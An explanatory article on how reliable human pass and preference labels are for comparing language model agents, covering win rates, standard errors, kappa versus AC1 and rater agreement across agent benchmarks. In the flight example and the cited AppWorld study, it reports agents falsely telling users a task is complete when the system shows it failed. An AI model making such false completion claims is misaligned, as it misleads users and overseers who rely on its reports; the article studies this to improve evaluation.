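# How reliable are human preference and pass-rate labels for comparing language model agents?

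## What does it mean to compare agents by human judgement?

A language model agent is a language model together with the software that lets it carry out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web search, a file editor or an airline's booking system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and software together. To find out which of two agents is better, developers and buyers often have people, called raters, look at what each one did. Raters can give two kinds of label. A pass label is a judgement of whether one attempt completed the task. A preference label is a choice of the better of two attempts at the same task. Software tests and other language models can produce the same kinds of label for much less money, but developers use human labels to calibrate language model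 graders, so errors in the human labels can carry over into the automatic ones.

### From an attempt to a rate

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a flight from Lisbon to Frankfurt from Thursday to Friday morning, for no more than €80. Agent A finds a 9:40 departure with a €60 change fee, makes the change and reports it. Agent B finds a 7:15 departure with no change fee, submits the change and gets an error from the airline's system, but tells the traveller that everything is arranged. The full record of each attempt, including messages, tool calls, tool results and final output, is called a trajectory. A rater who checks the airline's records passes A, fails B and prefers A. A rater who reads only the two closing messages would probably pass both, and might well prefer B because it found a flight with no change fee.

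One request is too few to compare two agents reliably, so suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 requests once. An agent's pass rate is the share of its attempts that raters mark as passed. If raters pass 62 of A's attempts and 55 of B's, the pass rates are 62% and 55%.

Now suppose raters compare the attempts in pairs, and they prefer A 45 times, prefer B 35 times and call 20 ties. The win rate is the share of comparisons an agent wins, and its value depends on how ties are counted. If each agent gets half of every tie, A's win rate is 55%. If ties are dropped, A has won 45 of 80, or 56.3%. If only outright wins count, A has 45%, which looks like a defeat unless the reader also knows that B has 35%. The choice matters more as ties become more common. An agent with 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties has a win rate of 60% if ties are dropped and 51% if they are split. The lower figure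 is a much fairer description of two agents that raters could hardly tell apart.

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports win rates before and after splitting ties, based on preference labels from a language model. Every agent was compared with the same opponent, an agent built on ChatGPT. On one group of requests, the paper's own model, ToolLLaMA, won 48.5% of comparisons and tied 13%, so splitting the ties raised its win rate to 55.0%. On another group, splitting ties reversed the order of two agents. ToolLLaMA won 49.5% of comparisons outright, and a version of ChatGPT with a more thorough search method won 47.5%. But the ChatGPT version tied twice as often, so it led by 57.3% to 54.5% after the ties were split.

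### Three sources of chance

If someone repeated the comparison of A and B, the numbers would differ because the tasks drawn, each agent's actions on a given run, and the rater judging the result could all vary.

The choice of tasks matters because an agent may succeed nine times in ten on one request and half the time on another. A batch with more multi-leg itineraries would lower both agents' pass rates, perhaps by different amounts.

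Chance variation between runs is the easiest kind to isolate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks and graded them with automated tests, so neither the tasks nor a rater's opinion varied. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The variation remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Some of this variation comes from the tools rather than the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists slow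 responses, usage limits and unstable services among the causes.

Raters can also interpret the same request differently. They may disagree about whether an 11:50 departure counts as Friday morning, or whether the €80 limit covers only the fee or also the difference in fare. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and many sensible requests would not meet it. The guide also describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the written criteria because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. A rater who follows the rules closely would fail that attempt, while a more practical rater would pass it.

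The standard error puts a size on this kind of chance. It is, roughly, the typical distance between the result of one such exercise and the average of very many. For a pass rate p from n independent tasks with one attempt each, it is √(p(1−p)/n). For A that is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, here from 52% to 72%. The 95% describes the method: over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the agent's long-run pass rate. For the difference between A and B the standard error is about 7 points if one treats the two sets of attempts as unrelated, and the interval runs from B ahead by 7 to A ahead by 21. So A's lead of 7 points is compatible with B being the better agent. (Both agents tried the same requests, and a calculation that uses this pairing can narrow the interval.)

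A standard error reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. The coding agent that ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% averaged 31.4%, and the standard error formula gives about 2.1 points for a single run on 500 tasks. The ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.0 points because they all used the same tasks. That smaller figure is a fair guide to how much a rerun on those 500 tasks would vary, but it is too low for a new set of tasks. Neither figure includes the rater's error. If one lenient rater judges all 100 flight requests, having that rater judge another 900 will narrow the confidence interval, but the pass rate will still be too high.

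### What the rater gets to see

A rater can usually judge a chatbot by reading its reply, because the reply is the product. An agent's closing message is often only a report on work stored elsewhere, such as in a booking database or a folder, and the report often doesn't match the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents claimed to have finished when the state of the system showed they had not. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, such claims made up 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that explicitly announce completion. In those cases, a rater who read only the closing message would see a false claim of success.

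If the task was to write a spreadsheet, raters can open the file, but it will not show whether the agent also sent an email nobody asked for. The full trajectory would show this, but trajectories are long and mostly irrelevant to the verdict. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 trajectories of web agents, which averaged 12.3 steps. On average, only 3.1 of those steps held evidence that a person would need to check the answer. Raters can be given something shorter, but a summary written by the model may misdescribe what it did, and a link to a source page may open without the filters the agent had applied.

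The same team asked 14 people to check agents' answers and correct them where necessary. When the agent was wrong, participants using a standard view, with the answer, source links and step-by-step record, submitted the right answer in 17 of 28 trials (60.7%). With an interface that reopened the relevant pages as the agent had left them, they did so in 19 of 28 (67.9%). The overall difference in accuracy between the interfaces was not statistically significant. The low accuracy is more informative than the difference, because people with the full record still submitted a wrong answer in more than a third of these trials.

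*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with contracted annotators, who first judged each trajectory on their own and then saw an automatic grader's verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Some of these changes may reflect deference to the software, but Rosset and colleagues attribute them to failures the annotators had missed. If that is right, human pass labels probably overstate how often agents succeed on long trajectories.

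For a task like rebooking a flight, the best evidence is the changed state of the system. Even a screenshot is a weak substitute because, as *EnvOS* (2026) points out, a faulty review page can display a new value that the database never recorded. The opposite mismatch also happens. In a case from *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), an agent had its answer and reported full progress by the fourth step, but then produced badly formatted final actions, and the benchmark recorded an execution error.

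One argument for showing raters less is that users ultimately need the final answer and care less about how the agent reached it. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes this view and bases its score only on the request and the final answer. This is reasonable for looking up a fact, although a rater who sees only the answer cannot easily tell a fact the agent found from one it made up. It does not work for the flight, where the user needs a seat on the plane. Anthropic also advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, but it counts the state of the database as part of what the agent produced.

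Raters also need to know what they are judging. Rosset and colleagues ask for two separate labels, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user's goal was met. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall can get full marks for its work and still fail on the outcome. If the airline's website had been down, agent A would have been in the same position, and raters without instructions would have disagreed about how to rate it.

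### Where the two measures come from

For tool use, the pairing of pass rate and win rate goes back to ToolEval, the grader that Qin and colleagues built for *ToolLLM* in 2023. Their agents worked with more than 16,000 programming interfaces from a public marketplace. The interfaces changed over time and any request had many valid solutions, so Qin and colleagues could not use a fixed answer key. Instead, they had ChatGPT label each attempt as pass, fail or unsure at least four times, and took the majority label. An agent also passed if it had tried every interface, received nothing useful and given up, so a pass did not always mean that the user got what they wanted.

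The win rate was meant to measure how well an agent had done the job, using criteria such as the richness of the answer, its accuracy and the number of redundant calls. But it depended partly on the pass label, because a passed attempt automatically beat a failed one, and ChatGPT compared only pairs in which both attempts had passed or both had failed.

To check ChatGPT as a grader, Qin and colleagues took 300 instructions per method and had people label passes for three agents and preferences between two. ChatGPT agreed with the people on 87.1% of passes and 80.3% of preferences. The second figure would make it about as good a grader as another person if two people agree on 80% of preferences, but a good deal worse if they agree on 95%. Qin and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed. They write only that experts "often disagree with each other" about the better solution, some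 favouring a quick answer from a few calls and others one that the agent had cross-checked with many. OpenBMB's *ToolEval Leaderboard*, the project's public ranking, repeats the two percentages, also without a human baseline.

A year later, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *StableToolBench* that they could not reproduce the published pass rates, partly because many of the interfaces had stopped working and partly because of the scoring. A language model first judged whether each task was solvable, and every attempt at a task it judged unsolvable then passed. They ran the same ChatGPT model with two search methods on the same 200 tasks. The grader labelled 23 tasks unsolvable in the first run of the simpler method and 68 in the first run of the more thorough one. The pass rate rose from 33.0% to 50.5%, but nearly all of the increase came from tasks labelled unsolvable. The number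 of answers that the grader judged to have solved the task fell from 19 to 17.

Guo and colleagues therefore fixed the set of tasks in advance. Three language models, rather than people, judged which tasks were solvable, and 765 of the original 1,100 remained. On a sample of 100 tasks labelled by three annotators, the models matched the human judgement of solvability only 71% to 82% of the time. The final set therefore probably includes some impossible tasks and leaves out some possible ones.

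They also replaced the grader with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, and tested both graders against the annotators' labels on 50 answers and 50 comparisons. GPT-3.5, the model family behind ToolEval's grader, matched the labels on 68% of the answers and 56% of the comparisons, while GPT-4 Turbo matched them on 74% and 78%. With 50 comparisons, the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. That range includes the 50% expected from random guessing and is entirely below the 80.3% that Qin and colleagues had reported. The two checks used different attempts and different people, and we don't know how often ToolEval's raters agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the graders and how much from the human labels.

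## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can the number hide?

To get the human baseline that ToolEval lacks, researchers have two raters label the same attempts. They then calculate raw agreement, the share of attempts to which both raters give the same label.

For preference labels, even this simple count depends on how one treats ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a test of a system that proposes research ideas, human annotators agreed in 90% of comparisons if only opposite choices count as disagreement, but in 44% if labels must match exactly, ties included. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses a rule in between, giving half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a side.

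### Correcting for luck

Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance. Suppose two raters ignore the work and each pass 95% of attempts at random. They will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of how consistently language models grade text, uses these figures to argue that 90% agreement can be worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is the best-known correction for two raters:

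κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own share of pass and fail labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to p_e, and a negative value means agreement below p_e.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents an Apple benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, includes a table small enough to work through by hand. In the benchmark, a language model plays the user and talks to the agent. This simulated user can make mistakes, such as leaving out part of the request, so another model judges whether it behaved plausibly. To check that judge, one person labelled the simulated user's behaviour in 100 trajectories.

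| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The person and the judge both passed 73 of the 100 trajectories and both failed 4, so raw agreement is 77%. Overall, the person passed 90% and the judge 79%. If their labels were statistically independent, both would pass 0.90 × 0.79 = 71.1% of trajectories and both would fail 0.10 × 0.21 = 2.1%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 73.2%, and kappa is (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732), or 0.14.

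If the person and the judge had each passed half of the trajectories and still agreed on 77% of them, expected agreement would drop to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa would rise to 0.27 / 0.5 = 0.54. Kappa would be almost four times as large as before, even though they would disagree just as often.

The same benchmark has a real example of more evenly split labels. Human annotators marked the agent as successful in 44% of trajectories, and the judge matched their majority label 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Raw agreement is only 9 points higher than for the labels about the simulated user, but kappa is 0.57 higher. Most of the difference in kappa comes from the skew in the labels about the user.

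In the extreme case where one rater gives every item the same label, expected agreement equals raw agreement, so kappa is zero however often the two raters match. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, where some annotators chose the dominant label for every item in a subset. A judge that passed all 100 of the simulated users above would also have had a kappa of zero, despite matching the person 90% of the time.

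### Is kappa at fault, or the sample?

Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and they have argued about it for decades. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that the coefficient is at fault. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, and one question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and one evaluator gave that answer for all 57. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04, which would normally suggest that the evaluators agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

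The statistician Kilem Gwet explains the objection in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*. Cohen's p_e is a probability of agreement only if the two raters label independently, and competent raters looking at the same work don't. Some of their agreement may be luck, but surely less than the 73% that the formula gives for the table above. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but sets p_e to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. For the simulated user, π is 0.845, p_e is 0.262 and AC1 is 0.69. Zec and colleagues recommend using AC1 in every case.

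AC1 can be high even when raters agree only by chance. If two raters ignore the work and each pass 90% of attempts at random, they agree 82% of the time. Their kappa is correctly 0, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.78. With two categories, AC1 subtracts 2π(1 − π) for chance agreement, where π is the share of passes. This is the probability that two randomly drawn labels differ, so AC1 subtracts less as the labels become more lopsided. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample when labels were skewed. It also cites the objection that AC1 rests on a different model and estimates something else, so it isn't a corrected version of kappa.

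Kappa's defenders seem to be right when the goal is to check a judge. The 73 trajectories that both the judge and the person passed are little evidence of whether the judge can spot a misbehaving simulated user. The judge caught 4 of the 10 failures that the person found, and the person rejected 17 of the 21 failures it flagged. A low kappa reflects these disagreements, which an AC1 of 0.69 would hide. But ten failures are too few to establish how well the judge finds them. Labeling more trajectories in which the user probably failed would address this, though such a sample would no longer have the natural pass rate.

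Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the difficulty of detecting rare failures, and consider the simulated user reliable because failures were rare. They also removed every scenario in which the judge had marked the simulated user as failing, and found that the ranking of agents barely changed. This check provides limited reassurance because it depends on the same judge.

### More raters and missing labels

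Kappa is one of a family of coefficients that differ mostly in what they treat as expected agreement. Applied to the same 100 trajectories, they give very different results:

| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.732 | 0.14 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.738 | 0.12 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.738 | 0.13 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.262 | 0.69 |

Fleiss' kappa suits studies with three or more raters in which every item gets the same number of labels. It averages agreement over all pairs of labels on an item and calculates the agreement expected by chance from all raters' pooled labels. With two raters, as here, it reduces to Scott's pi, an older coefficient.

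Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works when some labels are missing or the number of raters varies. Haldar and Hockenmaier chose it partly because the chatbot conversations they studied had two to five human labels each. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, if one rater prefers agent A and another calls a tie, that can count for less than if the second had preferred agent B. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters on an ordered scale. For two raters with no missing labels, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha pools the two raters' pass rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, incorrectly describes the two as equal in that case.

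AC1 suits heavily skewed labels when the goal is to measure how reliably raters agree overall, not whether they can identify the rare cases. PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) fixes expected agreement at one half for a two-way choice, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports PABAK alongside Cohen's kappa because most of the labels in that study were "correct". Printing the full table of counts is better still, since readers can calculate any of these coefficients from it.

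Ma and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to test whether people could agree on the agents' success. Three experts in tool-using agents independently labelled the same 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of the trajectories on average, which implies that all three gave the same verdict on 84 and split two to one on the other 16. Fleiss' kappa and the mean of the three pairwise Cohen's kappas were both 0.782. The pairwise kappas ranged from 0.772 to 0.798, so no expert disagreed with the other two much more than they disagreed with each other.

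A single coefficient can also hide disagreement if it combines several questions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) had five experts rate the output of ChatInvent, an agent that AstraZeneca's chemists use. The overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. It was 0.63 for completeness, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity and staying within scope. The overall figure is higher than the average of the four because it also reflects differences between the questions. If most outputs are clear but few are complete, raters will seem to agree partly because they all give higher marks for clarity. On scope, one expert marked 1 of the 30 outputs as below target and another marked 13, which suggests that the experts interpreted the instructions differently more than they disagreed about the agent.

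### What "substantial" means

Papers often translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. Reaching 0.61 therefore doesn't in itself make labels good enough to compare two agents.

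People also use the terms for levels of agreement loosely. Ma and colleagues say all four candidate judges reached "substantial" agreement with the human majority, although the lowest kappa was 0.578. Cut-offs vary too. Zec and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as high agreement, while Haldar and Hockenmaier use 0.8 as the usual threshold, so a kappa of 0.7 would meet the first cut-off but not the second.

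The scale makes even less sense for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using it this way because values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable, but *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating things in video, applies it to an AC1 of 0.879. In the simulated-user table, agreement on the same 100 pairs of labels is "slight" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

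Words such as "fair" also hide how uncertain a coefficient from a small sample can be. For the kappa of 0.14, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.36, or from slightly worse than chance to "fair". For the three annotators' 0.782, a rough calculation gives 0.68 to 0.88. Many studies of agents use fewer trajectories than this. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of how coding agents use graphical interfaces, two reviewers labeled just 32 trajectories in common. They agreed on all 32 about whether the agent had ever looked at the relevant part of the interface. Two reviewers who disagreed 9% of the time in the long run would still agree on all 32 about one time in twenty.

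Some published confidence intervals are wrong. Zec and colleagues report a kappa of 0.735 (interval 0.377 to 1.000) and an AC1 of 0.750 (interval 0.746 to 0.754) for an overall rating of the quality of 57 clinical trials. Both coefficients come from the same labels, which were fairly evenly split, so the intervals should be about equally wide. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a formula built into several statistics packages cannot be used for confidence intervals. A safer method is to resample the trajectories with replacement a few thousand times, recalculate kappa each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

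### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Even a high, precisely estimated agreement coefficient shows only that raters are consistent. Two raters would agree perfectly but both be wrong if they read only agent B's closing message about the flight.

Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose two raters are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement on a pass label is a² + (1 − a)². The 89.3% agreement in *MM-ToolSandBox* would then mean that each annotator was right about 94% of the time. But shared mistakes don't lower agreement, so if all three annotators missed the same kind of hidden failure, they could agree just as often and be right much less often. Rosset and colleagues' annotators seem to have overlooked failures of this kind.

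The design of a study can make shared mistakes more likely. Ma and colleagues gave their annotators the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes that the model judge received. This is a sensible way to test whether people and the judge apply the criteria alike, but an error in the criteria would mislead them all. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing raters towards the same shortcuts. In *CUA-SWE*, the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results and some example cases, though not the first reviewer's new labels.

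Adjudication, in which raters settle their disagreements by discussion or a further decision, can correct mistakes that someone noticed but not those that everyone made. Agreement calculated after adjudication is meaningless, so *CUA-SWE* reports its figures from before that step.

Low agreement does not prove that the raters were careless, either. Each may be applying a sensible reading of the task consistently, as with the 11:50 departure. A clearer task description would help more than better raters. (For a comparison of agents, what matters is whether such differences favour one agent over the other.)

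### Would the same rater give the same label again?

Two raters may disagree because they have different standards or because each is inconsistent. To separate these explanations, researchers have to show raters some of the same work again and compare the new labels with the old ones. They seldom do this, and Haldar and Hockenmaier write that existing benchmarks contain no such data for their human labels. Repeating the work with people means paying for it twice and waiting for them to forget their first answers. The test is easier with a language model. When Haldar and Hockenmaier ran one model judge three times on the chatbot conversations, it gave the same verdict every time in only 61.3% of cases.

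Granqvist and colleagues did run this test on an agent's work, on a very small scale. Five experts each rated a set of 35 questions that included five repeats. On the repeats, they gave the same rating as before 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between different experts, on the full set, was 0.59. The experts were only somewhat more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that a good part of their disagreement came from inconsistency rather than different standards. Five questions are too few to be sure, though, and some experts may have remembered their earlier ratings because the repeats were in the same set.

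*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) left a longer gap between ratings, but tested preferences between two written responses rather than agents' trajectories. Ten people repeated their choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the study used only the "much better" ones to test its models.

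In a simple model, random error alone can produce 68% agreement. Suppose each person has a settled preference in every comparison but picks the other response one time in five, at random. They will match their own earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and two people with identical settled preferences will agree with each other equally often.

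## How well do people agree on whether an agent completed its task?

Two people who independently review an agent's work on a website, a phone or a desktop computer usually agree on whether it completed the task. In four studies, they agreed about 80% to 90% of the time. In a fifth, raters used criteria written for each case to judge whether an agent had behaved safely, and they agreed 97% of the time.

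### The measurements

For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts who research web agents label 1,302 trajectories from four language models. The tasks came from five existing benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in office software. The experts looked at the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They answered whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had done anything that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop.

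The experts' agreement on success was 89.3%. This figure covers only GPT-4o on WebArena tasks, though Rosset and colleagues quote it as the agreement for the whole benchmark. GPT-4o attempted 100 of those tasks, so a second expert labelled at most 100 trajectories for this check, about a thirteenth of the total. We don't know how often the experts would have agreed on the rest.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement across its whole dataset. Nine graduate students, all experienced Android users, labelled 931 attempts by four agents to complete tasks in 59 phone apps. Two to four of them independently labelled each attempt, using a video of the run and screenshots from before and after every step. Pairs of raters agreed 88.4% of the time on average, which is slightly lower than the figure for web agents but better supported.

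*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement. Six computer science graduate students labelled 1,128 trajectories, some of them 100 steps long, from web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu agents. Three students labelled each trajectory independently. All three gave the same verdict on 75% of the trajectories, which makes the pairwise agreement 83.3%. The study also reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Ordinary alpha cannot exceed about 0.67 when three raters agree this often on a two-way choice, so the published value isn't comparable with coefficients from other studies.

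The contracted annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues agreed even less often. Before they saw the automatic grader's verdict, two annotators gave the same outcome label to 79.6% of 103 attempts at web tasks, with a kappa of 0.57. They had already practised on ten trajectories with known answers, so unfamiliarity with the instructions probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

The highest agreement was on whether agents acted safely, rather than whether they completed their tasks. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid unsafe steps in long tasks, and had two people separately label 216 trajectories as safe, unsafe or ended by a technical failure. Without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts, they agreed on 210, or 97.2%. The sample contained 72 trajectories from each of three models, and the grader's results for those models suggest that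 about a third of the trajectories were safe, so the high agreement probably isn't explained by nearly every trajectory being unsafe.

| Study | Verdict | Trajectories with two or more raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Task success | About 100 | 89.3% | About 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Task success | 931 | 88.4% | About 0.77 |
| Sun and colleagues | Task success | 1,128 | 83.3% | About 0.66 |
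| Rosset and colleagues | Task success | 103 | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Chen and colleagues | Safety | 216 | 97.2% | About 0.94 |

Only the kappa of 0.57 was published. The others are rough estimates that assume each rater passed attempts at the same rate as the study's final labels or, for safety, the automatic grader. None of the samples is heavily skewed toward passes or failures, so the studies rank in the same order by kappa as by raw agreement.

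### Easy failures raise agreement

The studies differ in their raters, agents, tasks and instructions, so we can't tell exactly why some report higher agreement than others. Some probably do so partly because they include more attempts that are easy to judge. For example, an agent that runs out of steps halfway through a task has almost certainly failed, and a rater can see this without reading closely.

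Rosset and colleagues found that the agent exceeded its step limit in 707 of the 1,302 web trajectories that Lù and colleagues had collected. The experts judged 94% of these to be failures. In the other 595, the agent stopped on its own, and the experts judged 52% to be successful. Raters will probably disagree more often about the second group, where a failed attempt can look much like a successful one.

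Before anyone labelled the runs, Sun and colleagues used an automatic filter to discard those that had suffered a network fault, a frozen program or a persistent anti-bot block, so that any remaining failure would be the agent's own. This made the test fairer to agents, but it probably lowered agreement between the raters by removing some failures that were easy to judge. A team can therefore learn little about the reliability of its own labels from another team's agreement percentage unless the two have a similar mix of attempts.

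### What counts as success

Many requests leave out details, and raters make different assumptions about them. In one task from the safety study, an agent must book a row of theatre seats for "the product leads", using the office credentials and "the card we used last time". The agent finds several saved cards and no list of names. If it picks a card, guesses the names and books the seats, some raters would call the task complete and others would not.

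Chen and colleagues avoid this disagreement by setting criteria in advance. In this case, the agent must notice the missing details before it tries to book. The request is deliberately vague, but the raters know specifically what to look for, which probably explains much of their 97% agreement. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whoever wrote the criteria. A group of language models drafted them and human experts reviewed them.

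Rosset and colleagues use general rules instead. An agent passes if it asks the user for missing information, but if it makes an assumption, it fails when the result doesn't match what the user meant. Raters may still have to guess what that was. They are also supposed to forgive small departures from the request, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested purchase such as a warranty. A restaurant booking can pass even if the agent used a different booking site from the one the user named. Without a rule about small departures, two careful raters could easily label that booking differently.

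Correct answers can cause disagreement too, if the agent never checked them. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes, and the agent correctly replies "6 pm" without opening the museum's website. Sun and colleagues would fail the attempt because they require the agent to obtain or confirm its answer during the task. A rater who sees only the request and the final answer, as in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, could not apply that rule.

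Rosset and colleagues also fail claims that have no support in the screenshots, but they let agents draw some conclusions from what is missing. If an agent has looked through a business's website and found no booking page, it may report that online booking is unavailable. One of their annotators at first gave an agent credit for a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, but on a second look found none of them in the screenshots. The annotator described this as "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge".

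The strict rule is better for judging whether the agent's method will work next time, and the lenient rule for judging whether this user got what they asked for. An agent that often answers from memory will have a higher pass rate under the lenient rule, so a comparison between agents has to use the same rule for both.

The checking programs that come with many benchmarks can be stricter than any of these raters. On the web tasks, the official checks accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts had passed. In one case, a user asked which national park was closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the check required the park's name alone and failed the attempt. The checks were sometimes too lenient as well, since the experts rejected about 16% of the attempts that the checks had accepted.

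These errors affected some agents more than others. Across all the tasks, the experts passed 31.3% of attempts by GPT-4o and 22.3% by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The official checks passed 16.3% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, so if the experts were right, anyone relying on the official scores would have chosen the worse agent.

### Outcome, process and single criteria

Raters agree less often on how well an agent worked than on whether it succeeded. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to judge both, and they agreed on 79.6% of outcomes but only 72.8% of judgements about the process (kappa 0.45). To judge the process, a rater must decide whether each step was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time, and how much of the trouble the website caused.

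The annotators also scored the process from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. When the researchers converted these scores into pass labels, with 0.8 as the pass mark, agreement fell to 68.9%. The conversion creates some of this disagreement. Two raters who give scores of 0.75 and 0.85 have nearly the same opinion of the work, but their labels differ. The two annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average, so many pairs could have ended up on opposite sides of the pass mark.

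The pass rate also depends heavily on whether attempts are graded on outcome or process. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, the automatic grader built by Rosset and colleagues passed 63.5% of GPT-5's attempts for process and 39.9% for outcome. Raters who aren't told which to grade may choose different standards, and then their disagreements will have little to do with what the agent did.

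Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *AgentBoundary*, exact agreement was 49.6% on graded helpfulness and 98.6% on flags for tool misuse. These figures can't be compared directly as measures of difficulty, because a scale with several grades gives raters more ways to differ, and raw agreement on a rarely used flag is bound to be high.

*MKA* reports 99.8% agreement on single criteria. This is remarkably consistent if its raters worked independently, but if one reviewed labels the other had already assigned, it mostly means the reviewer found little to change.

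Agreement on single criteria isn't comparable with agreement on whole tasks. Suppose a task has five criteria, and two raters have a 97% chance of agreeing on each one, independently of the others. They will agree on all five only 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. Their verdicts on the whole task may match more often than that, because an attempt that fails any criterion fails the task, so raters who disagree about one criterion can still both judge the attempt a failure.

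Breaking a task into criteria can also introduce mistakes that agreement won't reveal, because raters can agree on every criterion and still fail a good attempt if the criteria are wrong. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and some songs by the performers on Spotify. A language model wrote a list of criteria that included ticket information and links, which the user had not requested. The agent scored 5 points out of 9 and failed. Under a better list that left out the extra requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

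### When agreed labels are wrong

After reading the automatic grader's reasoning, the contracted annotators revised some of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Agreement between them changed little, rising from 79.6% to 82.5% while kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. These figures alone would not reveal that the labels had become much stricter.

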